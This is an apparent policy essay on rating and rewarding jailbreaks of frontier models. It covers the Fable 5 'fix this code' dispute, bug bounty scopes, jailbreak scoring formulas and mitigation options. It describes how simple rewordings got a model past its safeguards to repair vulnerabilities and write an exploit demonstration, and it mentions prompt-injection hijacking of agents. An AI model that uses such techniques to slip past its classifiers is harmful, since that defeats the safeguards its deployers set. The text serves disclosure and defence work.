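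A jailbreak's rating could depend heavily on whether the baseline includes models that someone has already jailbroken. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300, and Grok cost $24 in its weakest area. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. If a $24 jailbreak of one model counts as an existing tool, the developer with the weakest safeguards sets the baseline for all the others, and a serious failure in another model could be rated CJS-0. Scorers could avoid this by recording the attacker's gain twice, once against models as sold and once against models that have already been jailbroken.

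### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic drafted the scale after an argument over one jailbreak left it without the use of its two newest models for more than two weeks.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company judged it too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave access to 12 companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair faults in their own software. On 9 June it released two products built on one newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went to everybody.

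Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 in its first days and found that it would repair code it had refused to review for security problems. Katie Moussouris, who read their report at Anthropic's request, explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that they only had to ask it to "fix this code". The researchers also tried the same request on Mythos and on Opus, an older Anthropic model. They still needed several manual steps to get from the repairs to working test scripts.

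Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that it reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

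The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The written order arrived at about 5.20 p.m. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from both models without government approval. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

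David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's reasons on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating a consumer product from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could not be serious, and pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals.

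The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export limits. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might try to copy it. Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Trust was already low because Anthropic had given Mythos access to about 50 organisations that were not on a government-approved list. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

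In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the flaws were few, minor and already known, that other public models could find them too, and that the technique gave attackers nothing specific to Mythos. It also argued that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that if one were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, nobody could release a new model.

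Each party had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to go public, so it badly needed the problem to be minor. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models, had labelled it a supply chain risk and was defending a lawsuit over that label. Sacks denied any connection. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, which makes it less likely that Amazon exaggerated the finding to hurt a competitor. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

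### Moussouris's reading and Anthropic's tests

Moussouris considered the exchange ordinary defensive work, not a bypassed guardrail. She also argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the model's ability to repair and test code in this way without making it worse at defence.

Moussouris is well qualified to judge, since she co-wrote the international standards on handling vulnerabilities and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, that Anthropic wasn't paying her. But Anthropic chose her as its reviewer, and she had spent years trying to loosen earlier export controls on hacking tools, so her opposition to new ones was no surprise. Officials distrusted her for a less relevant reason. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that, according to a source familiar with the administration's thinking, the administration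 viewed her as a "radical Democrat".

Kahn also gives the best reason to doubt that the exchange was harmless, which is that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it. An attacker with a copy of someone else's code could ask the model to "fix" it and read the changes as a list of weak points. Both descriptions of the exchange can be accurate, because attackers and defenders want the same information here.

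About 100 security professionals signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, asking the government to withdraw the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says they named GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 as able to do the same. The signatories work with these tools every day, so their view is good evidence of what the models can do. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself because, as Moussouris noted, her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report.

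The most useful evidence came at the end of the month in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic tested other models on the same vulnerabilities, and many less capable ones found them too, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also disclosed, as its first statement had not, that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic named could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from the previous year.

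The demonstration is the strongest evidence for the government's position. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, published in July with the CJS draft, puts exploit development in a "high-risk dual use" category that Anthropic expects to block. Anthropic described the reported behaviour as a borderline case involving routine defensive work, and most of it was. Defenders also write exploits, but Anthropic had decided not to let the public do so with this model.

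Anthropic's comparison shows fairly clearly that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything new, but it is much weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. The researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that their paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). A much stronger model can't do better than Haiku 4.5 on a test that Haiku 4.5 already passes. To find out whether "fix this code" gave access to abilities that only Mythos has, someone would have had to try it on code with hidden flaws that the other models miss. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no such abilities, but the results it published cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

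### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington on the weekend after the order, but the first round of talks ended without agreement. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could get past, which no developer knows how to build. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

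In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. It also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the center disagreed with another part of the department, which had found the safeguards inadequate.

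The figure applies to one technique. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier blocks requests without changing the model's abilities, so Fable 5 can still find the same vulnerabilities if someone asks in a way the classifier misses. When the classifier does block a request, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just listed among the models that can find these vulnerabilities. The fix therefore did little to keep this information from an attacker. It probably did more to show the government that Anthropic would act on a report, but the new classifier also blocks ordinary programmers' harmless requests more often. Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that she had warned about this.

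### What a severity scale would have settled

If everyone involved had already agreed to use CJS on 11 June, the jailbreak would have been rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's test results, which showed zero capability gain. Nobody would have gone on to score its discoverability, ease of weaponization or breadth. If they had, it would have scored high for discoverability, because "fix this code" is one of the most obvious requests a programmer can make. The manual steps would have lowered its score for ease of weaponization. It would probably have scored something for breadth, since it worked on several vulnerabilities.

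If a scorer had given the jailbreak even the lowest mark above zero for capability gain, the other three axes would have counted and the level could have been much higher. Under the draft, the dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether other available models can do the same thing. Engineers can test that in an afternoon. Officials and Anthropic could have run the comparison together before anyone set a deadline, which would have been better than arguing about whether the jailbreak was "serious".

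CJS might not have changed the decision. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because they didn't reach the standard Mythos had set. On this view, the danger depends on what the underlying model can do, so any way past its safeguards is alarming, whatever output it first produces. Anthropic judged the danger by the output the jailbreak had actually produced. CJS takes the same approach, so officials who rejected that approach in June would have had good reason to reject the scale too. They could have argued for raising the level, but under the draft, scoring stops at zero, and it isn't clear that the discretion to raise a score applies after that.

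A severity level also doesn't determine what anyone should do about a jailbreak. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The draft sets no level at which a developer should withdraw a model or a government may order it to do so. Senator Mark Warner, who favours stricter oversight of AI, criticised the order for lacking "clear rules and consistent standards" and wanted Congress to write them into law. A severity scale could be part of such a law, but officials couldn't have used it to find out whether a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, and it couldn't have made them trust a company that had given more organisations access than they had approved.

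### Who should own the scale

Anthropic wrote the draft weeks after losing access to its own products over a jailbreak that the draft would rate at zero. There are still good reasons for the rule that have nothing to do with Fable 5. The company also worked on the draft with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, which reported the jailbreak. But nearly all the partners sell or depend on AI models, and a lenient scale would suit most of them.

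The same problem arises each time somebody uses the scale. The developer usually has the best information about its own model and the strongest reason to find that a jailbreak adds nothing. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many of the leading developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that these companies still contest how severe its findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A published scale would at least let an outsider say which axis a company had got wrong, if the company also published its score on each axis, the comparison models and the date. FIRST already requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the vector, so that others can see how they arrived at the score.

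The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that an independent body should take over the scale, and suggests OWASP, whose own AI Vulnerability Scoring System had reached version 0.8 by the summer. That system covers AI faults in general, including poisoned training data, and deals first with the risks of agents. Its founding members come from government agencies and banks as well as AI companies. The newsletter's writer, who is one of them, admits to being biased, but the suggestion is still good because it would give people outside the AI industry a say in what counts as severe.

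The industry has so far done this work itself. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. A scale shared by several competing developers is better than one company's because rivals can point out when a developer rates its own failures too leniently, although they all still have an interest in low scores.

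A rival scale shows how much the choice of criteria matters. 0DIN, a programme that buys reports of jailbreaks, rates techniques from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula as

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique works on, and BM is the share of tested models it works on. RT measures how well the technique transfers to other subjects, and FD rates the resulting outputs. All four run from 0 to 1. A technique that works on six of ten models from three of five vendors, with an RT of 0.5 and an FD of 0.8, scores 6.3. If it worked on all ten models, it would score 7.9.

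0DIN scores a technique higher the more models it works on. Under CJS, a technique's capability gain score is lower if other public models already give the same help. Both approaches are reasonable, because 0DIN wants to rank techniques that threaten the whole industry, while Anthropic wants to know how much harm a weakness in one model causes. But the same jailbreak could be rated severe on one scale and negligible on the other, and a minister or journalist who saw only the number wouldn't know why.

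Both scales also give a technique the same rating wherever the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can change a company's live systems on its own. A jailbreak that could embarrass the chatbot's operator could ruin the other company. Operators would have to adjust the ratings themselves, and the newsletter expects that most won't, since most never adjusted CVSS scores. The US cybersecurity agency CISA eventually stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores. It now uses a decision process that also takes into account whether attackers are exploiting a fault and how exposed the affected system is.

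### Harms that a cyber scale can't rate

Anthropic wrote CJS for cyberattacks and doesn't claim that it fits anything else. Even fraud and scams are outside the scope of the classifiers it accompanies. The four axes would apply fairly well to chemical and biological weapons, where it also matters how far the output takes somebody beyond what they could already do. A chemist or biologist would have to judge that, though.

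Severity scales that stop scoring when a jailbreak provides no new capability don't carry over to self-harm. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager gives him no new capability, and he may already know everything it tells him about methods. The score for capability gain would be zero, and staff would file the conversation as informational. Hate speech would get the same result because anyone can write a slur without help, and so would a sexual image of a real woman if plenty of other programs can make one.

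A severity scale for these harms would have to be based on how badly the person is hurt, how many others the same failure could reach, and whether the injury can be undone. It would also have to cover answers to plain requests, since a vulnerable user is unlikely to write a jailbreak prompt. Microsoft lists such content but gives it no severity rating. A company that rated it with CJS levels would be giving its most vulnerable users the lowest priority.

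## Deciding which reports a reward programme accepts

Even when a jailbreak is rated severe, payment for reporting it depends on the scope of the company's bug bounty, which sets out the faults the company will pay outsiders to report. Researchers read the scope before they start work, so it has to specify which harms and products count, how reliably an attack must work, who may take part and how much a successful attack pays. A good scope also explains where to send reports that the bounty doesn't cover.

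OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its first bug bounty, which opened in April 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked people to report these issues through a separate form. By 2024, its rules listed DAN and similar prompts as ineligible for rewards, along with getting the model to write malicious code. Warnings in capital letters above and below the list told readers to stop and not skim it, which suggests that people had been submitting jailbreaks anyway.

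According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no tech company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Several now have one, but they pay for very little of what people call jailbreaking.

### Which harms and products count

OpenAI now has separate programmes for security, safety and biology. OpenAI (2026) launched the Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March to cover abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The programme's description gives the most space to the hijacking of AI agents through indirect prompt injection, which many teams would call a security vulnerability. Reporters don't have to choose the right programme, because OpenAI's staff can move reports between the security and safety programmes.

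The safety programme also pays for reports of ways to get round account bans and of leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including model output that reveals information about the model's reasoning. A forbidden answer can therefore earn a reward if it exposes proprietary information, but generally not for helping someone make a poison.

OpenAI's announcement is unclear about which jailbreaks qualify. It says jailbreaks are out of scope, but then excludes "general content-policy bypasses" only if they have no demonstrable impact on safety or abuse. Its examples are rude language and information that a search engine would easily find. OpenAI will also consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few jailbreaks will meet the second condition, which repeats the 2023 objection. Someone with a jailbreak that writes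 convincing phishing emails can't tell from this whether OpenAI would pay for it.

OpenAI has run private reward campaigns for jailbreaks that pose biological risks. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the latest of these into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6. The programme pays for universal jailbreaks that get the model to answer a predefined set of biosafety questions.

Google's AI programme, which dates from October 2025, excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists what Google pays for, including attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data without the user's approval or copy a model's parameters. A prompt injection that emptied someone's inbox would presumably qualify because of its result. Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's data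 in a flagship-tier product, such as the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for one in a standard-tier product.

An earlier rule from Google (2023) excluded harm that was "already possible with other tools". One of its examples was using an AI product to find a vulnerability in open-source software that public analysis tools could also find. Under that rule, a report of the code repairs that caused the trouble over Fable 5 would probably have earned no reward.

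Anthropic has an ordinary security bounty, an invitation-only programme for biological jailbreaks and an open channel for cyber jailbreaks. The security bounty's rules, published on 7 May 2026, exclude jailbreaks and give an email address for reporting them. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the invitation-only programme, which pays for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic asked researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can use this channel but nobody gets paid.

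Some people think outside pressure made Anthropic more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones, because the company badly needed to show the government that it would deal with reports. The timing supports this explanation. The reason may also be partly practical, since biological answers are harder to check and more dangerous to share.

Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, pay for security faults. In April 2026 Meta asked for reports of privacy or security issues in its language models, such as a way to extract training data, and didn't mention jailbreaks. In February xAI directed reports of jailbreaks to a safety mailbox. It also asked for each security report to include a CVSS vector, which is used to calculate a severity score. A jailbreak that only produces text would score 0.0.

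Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, which buys jailbreaks of other companies' models. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* offered $500 to $1,000 each. Eligible models included some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but 0DIN wouldn't pay for getting Claude models to discuss illegal drugs, or for getting Grok to discuss them or break copyright. It also advertised $100 for extracting a system prompt, but for every listed model, it marked that category as not applicable.

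| Programme | Date of terms | What it pays for | Jailbreaks | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | November 2026 | Security vulnerabilities | Excluded | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety | March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | Excluded, with case-by-case exceptions for some flaws | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology | July 2026 | Universal biological jailbreaks | Accepted from approved applicants | $50,000 |
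| Google AI | October 2025 | Altered accounts, stolen data and similar attacks | Excluded; users report them inside the product | $20,000, or $30,000 for outstanding reports |
| Anthropic model safety | May 2026 | Universal biological jailbreaks | Accepted from approved applicants | $35,000 |
| Anthropic cyber channel | July 2026 | Nothing | Accepted from anyone, for Fable 5 | None |
| Meta | April 2026 | Privacy and security faults | Not mentioned | Varies; the minimum is $500 |
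| SpaceXAI | February 2026 | Security vulnerabilities | Sent to a safety mailbox | $20,000 |
| 0DIN | June 2026 | Jailbreaks and faults in agents | Accepted, except some topics | $1,000 for a jailbreak |

### What counts as success

OpenAI's safety programme accepts an agent hijacking only if it works at least 50% of the time. The rule mainly makes reports easier to check. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes how Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a well-written report with a clear screen recording. They can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the fault appears only about once in a hundred tries. A tester would need roughly 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing such a fault. If an attack works half the time, five tries give a 97% chance of seeing it work.

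The threshold is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a hidden instruction takes over an email assistant one time in ten. It would fail OpenAI's test, but an attacker who sent it to 1,000 of the assistant's users could expect to get into about 100 inboxes. The rule should also state the number of tries, because a borderline attack could pass or fail a short test by luck. It would be fairer to require, say, five successes in 50 tries and to pay more for attacks that work more often.

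OpenAI sets a much stricter test for biological jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt that would get answers to all five of its questions from a clean chat without setting off moderation. The moderation condition is reasonable, since a developer has a chance to stop a user its systems have flagged.

But the test excludes some dangerous techniques. A technique that barely met FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak would answer all five questions in a single run only about 24% of the time, if success on each question were independent. An attacker could ask again or adapt the prompt to each question. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success, at its discretion.

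Anthropic uses a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Accepted participants see the questions, but Anthropic keeps the marking criteria internal and decides the result alone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria in enough detail for a specialist to apply them, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Publishing the criteria would help researchers decide whether weeks of work were likely to earn a reward, and it needn't reveal the questions.

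0DIN now accepts a jailbreak only if it works across at least two of the content boundaries for which 0DIN has a standard test. A prompt that unlocks only one forbidden subject no longer qualifies, even if it works reliably.

### Who may take part and what they earn

An open programme gets reports from people the company doesn't know, including those who find a jailbreak by accident. An invitation-only programme gets fewer reports, but the company can share material with participants that would be unwise to publish. Anthropic, for example, shares its harmful biological questions with accepted researchers and gives them free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers for authorised testing. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for their name, affiliation and experience. Both companies require a confidentiality agreement.

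Google's results suggest that invitations can improve the quality of reports. In the first year after Google extended its rewards to generative AI, it received more than 140 reports and paid out over $50,000, according to Brown and Jaycox. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across Google's wider reward programme. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. Rewards at the event averaged roughly $5,700 a report, compared with $360 in the first year. The rates paid for similar reports may also have differed, and neither figure covers ordinary jailbreaks, which Google excludes.

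The highest advertised reward is a poor guide to what most people earn. OpenAI offered up to $20,000 in 2023, but most of the first payments were between $200 and $300, as Fortune (2023) reported. A few days after the safety programme opened in 2026, DIGIT counted two rewards averaging $500. The security programme's recent payments averaged $590.95.

OpenAI has since raised its security rewards. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that rewards for faults rated medium or worse, measured at the middle of each range, rose on average to more than four times their earlier level. Critical faults in core products such as ChatGPT normally earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and only exceptional ones can reach $100,000. Clear reports with a reliable demonstration earn extra because they help engineers isolate and fix the fault.

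Rewards for biological jailbreaks have also grown. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2024, and the maximum had reached $35,000 by May 2026. OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. These increases make sense if jailbreaks are becoming harder to find. A researcher who spent $14,000, FAR.AI's minimum estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, would need a 56% chance of success to break even on a $25,000 reward and a 28% chance on a $50,000 one. The GPT-5.5 campaign offered its full reward only to the first person to succeed, so a researcher could find a jailbreak and still not receive the full amount.

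By comparison, 0DIN's $1,000 for a jailbreak is enough to reward one evening's successful experiment. 0DIN pays far more for attacks on agents. For applications, its *Program Scope* offers $1,000 to $5,000 for reading data without permission, $2,500 to $7,500 for changing it, and $5,000 to $15,000 for running commands. If an attack affects only what the model writes, 0DIN treats it as a jailbreak and pays the lower rate.

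The size of the reward matters partly because a researcher can do other things with a jailbreak besides report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that a malicious finder might sell one on a black market if no legitimate channel pays well. They give no example of such a sale, so it is hard to say how large a reward would prevent one.

### Where the excluded reports go

Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that these buttons capture details the safety teams need for diagnosis, such as the model version and the user's context. This helps because people often leave such details out of their reports.

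Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found them unsuitable for a serious report. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. The user can also fill in a separate legal form explaining why the content is unlawful in their country, but Google warns that sending it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither option has a place to describe the method, so Google's staff would see one bad answer even though the reporter may know how to produce many more. Google could keep collecting details automatically, add a box for the method, and give the reporter a reference number.

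Reporting to the SpaceXAI mailbox worked no better. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed it about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated response. The email included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. This is one case, described by the person who sent the report, and the company might have acted on it without replying. But a reporter who hears nothing more can't know whether anyone has read the message or whether the jailbreak still works.

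Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* was already offering a public form for universal biological jailbreaks in January 2026, and the company's security rules give an address for jailbreaks in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to disclose a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear jailbreak safely to a developer. They are right that these routes offer less than a bounty does. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but it isn't clear that this covers jailbreaks sent to the separate jailbreak address.

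They also cite grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI developers' safety practices. In summer 2026, it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The category covers more than reporting channels, so the grades only loosely support the complaint.

### The reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

Brown and Jaycox give the fullest defence of Google's decision to exclude jailbreaks from its reward programme. They argue that a jailbreak's impact is hard to assess because it usually affects only the user's own session, that staff struggle to identify duplicate reports, and that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, which could make it impossible to stop them all. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has also argued that fixing jailbreaks needs long-term work by several kinds of specialist.

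The point about sessions resembles Microsoft's former rule on responses that only the attacker sees. Both are reasonable for insults but not for weapon instructions, which can cause harm outside the session. That harm may be hard to estimate, but the difficulty isn't a reason to ignore it.

The supply of new wordings may well be endless, but developers can still make progress against known techniques. 0DIN tests new models against its catalogue of past jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing it. 0DIN promotes a scanner that uses known attacks, so it has an interest in showing that such tests are worthwhile. Still, the fall from 130 to 91 between two completed tests is fair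 evidence that some old jailbreaks stop working on newer models. It doesn't show how many new ones remain to be found, or whether bounty reports caused the improvement.

Duplicate reports are a better objection. Bounties normally pay the first person to report a fault, and Anthropic's security rules allow only one reward for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If staff applied that rule strictly to jailbreaks, they might only ever pay one person, because most jailbreaks share a cause, which is that refusal training can't cover every phrasing. If they counted every change of wording as new, one researcher could claim many rewards by rewording the same jailbreak. They could instead treat two reports as duplicates if the repair for the first also stops the second. The second reporter would have to wait for the repair, but staff could then decide by testing.

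Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that repairs are not always slow, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if they are wrong, slow repairs are a reason to learn about problems early. A company can pay for a useful report before it has a fix, much as Google pays for information when it gives researchers grants. Brown and Jaycox said in 2024 that Google planned to offer grants for studying jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and spot duplicates. Ten months later, Google's new programme still excluded jailbreaks.

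Companies have good reason to fear a flood of trivial reports. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes. In *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026), tech companies complain that poorly researched AI-written reports make real vulnerabilities harder to identify, and Google has frozen its open-source bounty. These reports concerned ordinary software. The problem could be worse for jailbreaks, because anyone with a chatbot account can produce a rude answer and claim a reward for it.

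Bounties may still work for jailbreaks despite the floods of reports. GitHub kept a public scheme, and Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written reports to its security programme if they are only theoretical. A jailbreak programme can similarly exclude swearing, drugs and easily found facts, and require reporters to show the technique working on several test questions before anyone at the company reads the answers.

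Grading takes longer when the output is technical. Specialists may need days to judge answers about chemistry, whereas OpenAI's 2023 bounty accepted or rejected a report within two hours on average in its first days. A fixed set of questions reduces the work because specialists can write the marking scheme once and use it for every submission. They can't do this when a programme invites reports of anything dangerous.

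HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* guide treats safety issues as a normal part of an AI bounty, alongside security. This support is unsurprising, since HackerOne earns money by running bounty programmes for other companies. The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are more convincing evidence, because both companies raised their rewards for universal jailbreaks after seeing the results of earlier rounds. Google's reasons justify paying for only some jailbreaks, but they don't justify leaving people to report the rest through a thumbs-down button.

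### Paying only for universal jailbreaks with severe harm

Limiting rewards to universal biological jailbreaks rules out most trivial reports. Getting a model to swear does not earn the $50,000, and a prompt that depends on the wording of one question will fail on the other four. Fewer people are likely to find a qualifying technique, so staff have fewer near-copies to compare. The money also goes towards failures that could hurt many people.

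The drawback is that a narrow jailbreak earns nothing, or perhaps a small discretionary payment, even if it lets someone do great harm. Someone trying to make one poison doesn't need a prompt that works for every biological question. An attacker could also combine several narrow jailbreaks, each for a different step. Anthropic's paid programme would have excluded the Fable 5 jailbreak because it was narrow and because it concerned computer security. The company's later cyber channel would accept a similar report, but without payment.

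Other dangerous subjects have no standing reward. Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's current one cover biology but not chemical or nuclear weapons, fraud, sexual images of real people, or encouragement of suicide. OpenAI might pay for a report about suicide under its exception for direct harm to users, but only if the reporter could suggest a discrete fix. Outsiders will rarely be able to do that for failures that develop over months of conversation.

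A programme can also exclude serious jailbreaks by covering too few products. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 campaign covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, its programming tool, so it excluded any jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT, even though far more people might have been able to use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend programmes that run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of campaigns of a month or two on one product. OpenAI's move to an ongoing biology programme meets part of that recommendation.

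Paying for all these reports would be expensive, and the arguments about duplicates and grading would return. Accepting them without paying would cost much less. Anthropic already accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks from anyone without offering a reward, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to do the same for chemical, biological and other kinds. Staff would still have to read the reports and reply, which SpaceXAI apparently failed to do even when a report was about a chemical weapon.

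## Reducing a jailbreak's effect when there is no code to patch

A programmer can fix an SQL injection vulnerability by correcting one line of code, but a jailbroken model has no such line because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together. Nobody can reliably identify which numbers to change so that the model refuses to help a poisoner but still helps a chemistry student.

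Developers therefore change both the model and the systems around it. In a serious case, they would use quick measures to limit the damage while they prepare slower ones.

### Five responses, from fastest to slowest

| Response | Time needed | What it stops | What it can break | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts | Minutes | People already using the jailbreak | Service for customers suspended by mistake | Appeals, and new accounts sending similar requests |
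| Restrict access | Hours | Everyone outside the permitted group | Legitimate work by people shut out | Other routes to the same model |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to write, longer to test | Some known wordings | Answers on unrelated subjects | Old jailbreaks and a broad sample of ordinary requests |
| Update a classifier | Days to weeks | The technique and many close variants | Harmless requests on the same subject | Old jailbreaks and harmless requests on that subject |
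| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | A wide range of techniques | Abilities and refusals that used to work | The full set of safety and ability tests |

Suspending an account doesn't stop the technique from working for anyone else who has it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several steps short of a ban, including closer monitoring and the loss of advanced biology or cyber abilities. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary that it can switch on for risky accounts. Companies that build products on the model can label requests by user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company. OpenAI still calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things.

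Restricting access works even if nobody yet understands the jailbreak, and Anthropic did it within hours for Fable 5. But it does the most damage to ordinary customers. A developer can also disable one ability and leave the rest, or pass risky requests to a weaker model.

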